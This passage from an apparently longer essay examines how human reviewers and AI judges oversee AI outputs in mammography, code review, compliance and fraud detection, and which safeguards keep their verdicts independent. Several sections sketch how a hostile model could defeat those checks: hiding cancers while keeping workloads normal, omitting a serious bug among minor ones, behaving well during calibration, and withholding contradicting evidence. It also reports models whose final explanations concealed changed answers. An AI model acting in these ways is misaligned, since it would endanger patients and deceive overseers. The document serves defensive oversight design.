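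This is strong evidence that an ordinary, well-tested predictor can save a lot of work here without missing more cancers, but we can learn little from it about a hostile one. Suppose each radiologist alone would find 70 of 100 cancers and two reading independently would find 91. A hostile triage model could send all 100 cases to a single reader, which would raise the number missed from 9 to 30. If it also left the cancers unmarked and the reader's detection rate fell to 39%, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the reader would miss 61.

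The model could keep the total workload normal by sending healthy women's scans to two readers instead. The cancers it hid might not appear until a year or two later. But every woman still gets at least one human reading, so this triage skips less human checking than the earlier example, where lists of 9,000 records went unchecked.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible errors in a piece of work and leaves the verdict to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this on code, using OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 generation. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed short programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported far more bugs that didn't exist.

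Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but added their own less often. This suggests people are better at rejecting a critic's false claims than at finding what it left out. A hostile critic could exploit this by listing several real but minor bugs and omitting a serious one.

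McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have agreed only because the critique was persuasive. Even so, the 6% suggests that an independent reviewer can easily miss what the first one missed.

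Critics have improved greatly since then, as the August bug hunt in Lean's kernel showed. Anyone could confirm the worst of those bugs by running a proof of False on the old version. When a reviewer can test each claim like this, a false claim only wastes the reviewer's time. If each test takes five minutes, a hostile critic that invents 20 bugs wastes 100 minutes, but a limit of five claims per review cuts this to 25. No such test exists for a claim that an argument is weak or a clause is unfair, so the critic can influence the reviewer's judgment. Debate adds an opposing model to limit that influence.

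### AI judges that see earlier verdicts

Developers often replace the human reviewer with an AI judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt included a supposed score from an earlier attempt, which was random but always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings when they saw this score. The average rating fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

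Kapetanovic and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to classify messages from a company's compliance system that humans had labeled. It corrected 21.6% of another model's mistakes when it worked without that model's label, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own, it switched to a wrong label on 17 (10%) when the prompt presented that label as an earlier verdict.

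A judge's confidence doesn't reveal this influence. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave the top score a probability of 93% when it didn't see the earlier score, but gave a score of 4 a probability of almost 100% when it did.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts helped in one test and not in another. In the first, only 7 of 163 correctly classified messages switched to the wrong label when the prompt included this warning. In the second, GPT-4.1 rated a summary, and seeing an earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The easiest reliable remedy is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt.

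### AI judges that see the reasoning

Another model's reasoning can mislead a judge or help it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked AI judges whether a small model's answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. Only 23% of the answers were correct. The table gives the judges' mistakes as a share of all answers, first when the judge saw only the answer and then when it also saw the reasoning.

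| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% → 65.8% | 3.6% → 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% → 22.0% | 2.6% → 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% → 18.0% | 2.0% → 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% → 5.8% | 2.2% → 10.2% |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, went from accepting about half of the wrong answers to about 86%. The strongest judge used the reasoning to find errors, but it also became too suspicious of correct answers. When a more capable model wrote the reasoning, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers. A judge that can find the errors in a weak model's reasoning may therefore still miss them when the model is as strong as the judge.

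### Passing uncertain cases to people

Some systems let an AI judge decide only the cases it can judge with high confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 95% probability of being better when A comes first but only 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which marks the case as uncertain.

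The system then needs a cutoff for how much uncertainty to allow. It tries possible cutoffs on comparisons that people have already judged, and chooses the one that allows the most uncertainty while meeting this condition:

number of errors − *α* × number of accepted verdicts ≤ −1

Here *α* is the highest acceptable error rate. If *α* is 10%, a cutoff that accepts 600 verdicts passes with 59 errors, because 59 − 60 = −1, and fails with 60. The margin of 1 is there in case the next verdict is wrong. In tests with *α* at 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong.

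People can judge the remaining cases, as in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026). *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two answers by producing a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer. It selects a single answer only when it can certify the choice.

These guarantees require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A steady bias doesn't break the guarantee, because it causes errors during calibration, which make the cutoff stricter. But a hostile model could behave well during calibration and mislead the judge afterward. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the wrong verdicts could include the most important ones.

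### What independent judgment costs

The average reading times from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time different remedies would take. The table is based on the assumption that a blind reading, in which the reader can't see the suggestion, takes as long as a reading without AI, 179 seconds.

| Procedure | Seconds per scan | Independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without AI | 179 | All |
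| Reading with the suggestion visible | 136 | None |
| The same, plus one scan with a known error for every 20 | 143 | None |
| The same, plus a blind second reading of 10% | 154 | The 10% |
| The same, plus a blind second reading of every scan | 315 | The second reader's |
| Blind reading first, then the suggestion | At least 179 | The first verdict, if recorded |

An independent human verdict on every scan takes at least 179 seconds, which eliminates the time saving. The blind 10% sample keeps more than half of the saving but has the limits of any random audit.

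### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest available protection. It seems to help people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft before seeing AI advice, and switches to wrong advice made up no more than 9% of either group's results. These rates include cases in which the advice was right, so they aren't directly comparable with the mammography figures.

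Having AI judges answer before they see a suggestion can fail badly if they may change their answers afterwards. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had four Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the prompt attributed the finding to a radiologist, but only one when the finding came from an image-analysis tool. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned 15 of 18 even when the finding came from the tool. The tool's finding also arrived in a different format, so the experiment doesn't prove that the radiologist's authority made the difference.

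The models' final explanations did not show that their answers had changed. For example, Claude Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was gone. Someone who read only the final explanation would think the image supported it. The software should therefore record the reviewer's first verdict and prevent the reviewer from replacing it. If the model's suggestion differs from that verdict, another reviewer can examine the case without seeing either answer.

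The software also has to hide the suggestion from the start. In Germany's screening program, some radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label in their list before opening a scan, and they sometimes chose their viewing software based on that label (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

### Showing evidence without a verdict

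Evidence can still bias a reviewer who doesn't see the model's verdict. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks for illegal cryptocurrency payments. One AI agent gathers evidence and another judges it, and both see a risk score from an earlier model. When the researchers changed only the score that the judge saw, all four models tested as judges reversed their verdicts on every real Bitcoin transaction. The prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to the score's risk level, but one model also reversed every verdict under a neutral prompt.

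They then hid the score from the judge. A Qwen judge still flagged 72% of the lawful transactions with high scores but only 37% of those with low scores. The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the scores, and details such as how many accounts it had looked up still reflected them. Hiding the score also raised the share of lawful transactions sent to human reviewers, from 57% to 73% with the Qwen judge and from 50% to 100% with a Llama judge.

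To make the judge independent, the designer would have to hide the score from the evidence-gathering agent too. If the untrusted model selects the evidence, the reviewer also needs access to the original material, because a hostile model can leave out whatever contradicts it.

An explanation doesn't undo the influence of a verdict the reviewer has already seen. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. Reading the reasoning didn't reduce the effect of biased answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

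### Inserting known errors

A supervisor can slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' work to measure how many they catch. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 20, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. The test takes little time, but it measures automation bias without removing it, because reviewers still see the suggestion.

The result applies only to errors like the inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder to spot and more serious than those ChatGPT made naturally. A hostile model's errors could be harder still to spot. The model also must not be able to tell which cases are tests, as with a random audit.

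### Blind second review

Screening programs that use two readers can save time by replacing one with AI, without showing anyone a suggestion. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, this halved human readings and found about as many cancers. But 38% more cases went to arbitration, in which radiologists settle disagreements (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026)).

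The same paper reports an experiment in which the human read second. Second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI than if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

Arbitration helps only when the readers disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), a study of eye scans, points out that arbitration can't correct an AI error that the human readers share. Arbitrators who see the AI's opinion may also defer to it, so a hostile model could still lead them to dismiss a cancer that the human reader had found.

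A program can prevent this by calling a woman back if either reader finds something suspicious. The model then can't overrule the blind reader's finding and can at most cause false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 50 of every 1,000 healthy women, up to 50 more would need further tests, compared with about 15 false alarms per 1,000 in MASAI. A cap on how many women the model can call back would limit these false alarms without weakening the human reader's verdict.
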